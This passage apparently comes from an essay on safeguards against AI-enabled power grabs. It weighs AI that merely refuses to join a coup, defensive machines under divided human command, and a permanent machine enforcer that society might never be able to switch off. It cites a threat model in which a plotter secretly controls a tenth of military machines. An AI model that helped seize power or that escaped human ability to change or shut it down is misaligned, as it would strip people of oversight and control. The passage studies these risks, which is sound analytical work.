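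AI that only refuses to take part in a power grab, as Anthropic's hard constraint requires, needs much less supporting infrastructure. It preserves something like the old protection that came from rulers needing many willing people, without creating a new power above the government. But it protects less, because, as Davidson has argued, a plotter who secretly controlled a tenth of military machines could win if most of them stood aside.

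Defensive machines under divided human command would close part of that gap, and people could still change the machines' instructions. This arrangement could fail if enough of the commanders joined a plot. A permanent enforcer would remove that risk, but a society that builds one may never be able to switch it off. That is a good reason to wait, since the society could still build one later, as long as its temporary protections are strong enough to keep that choice available.
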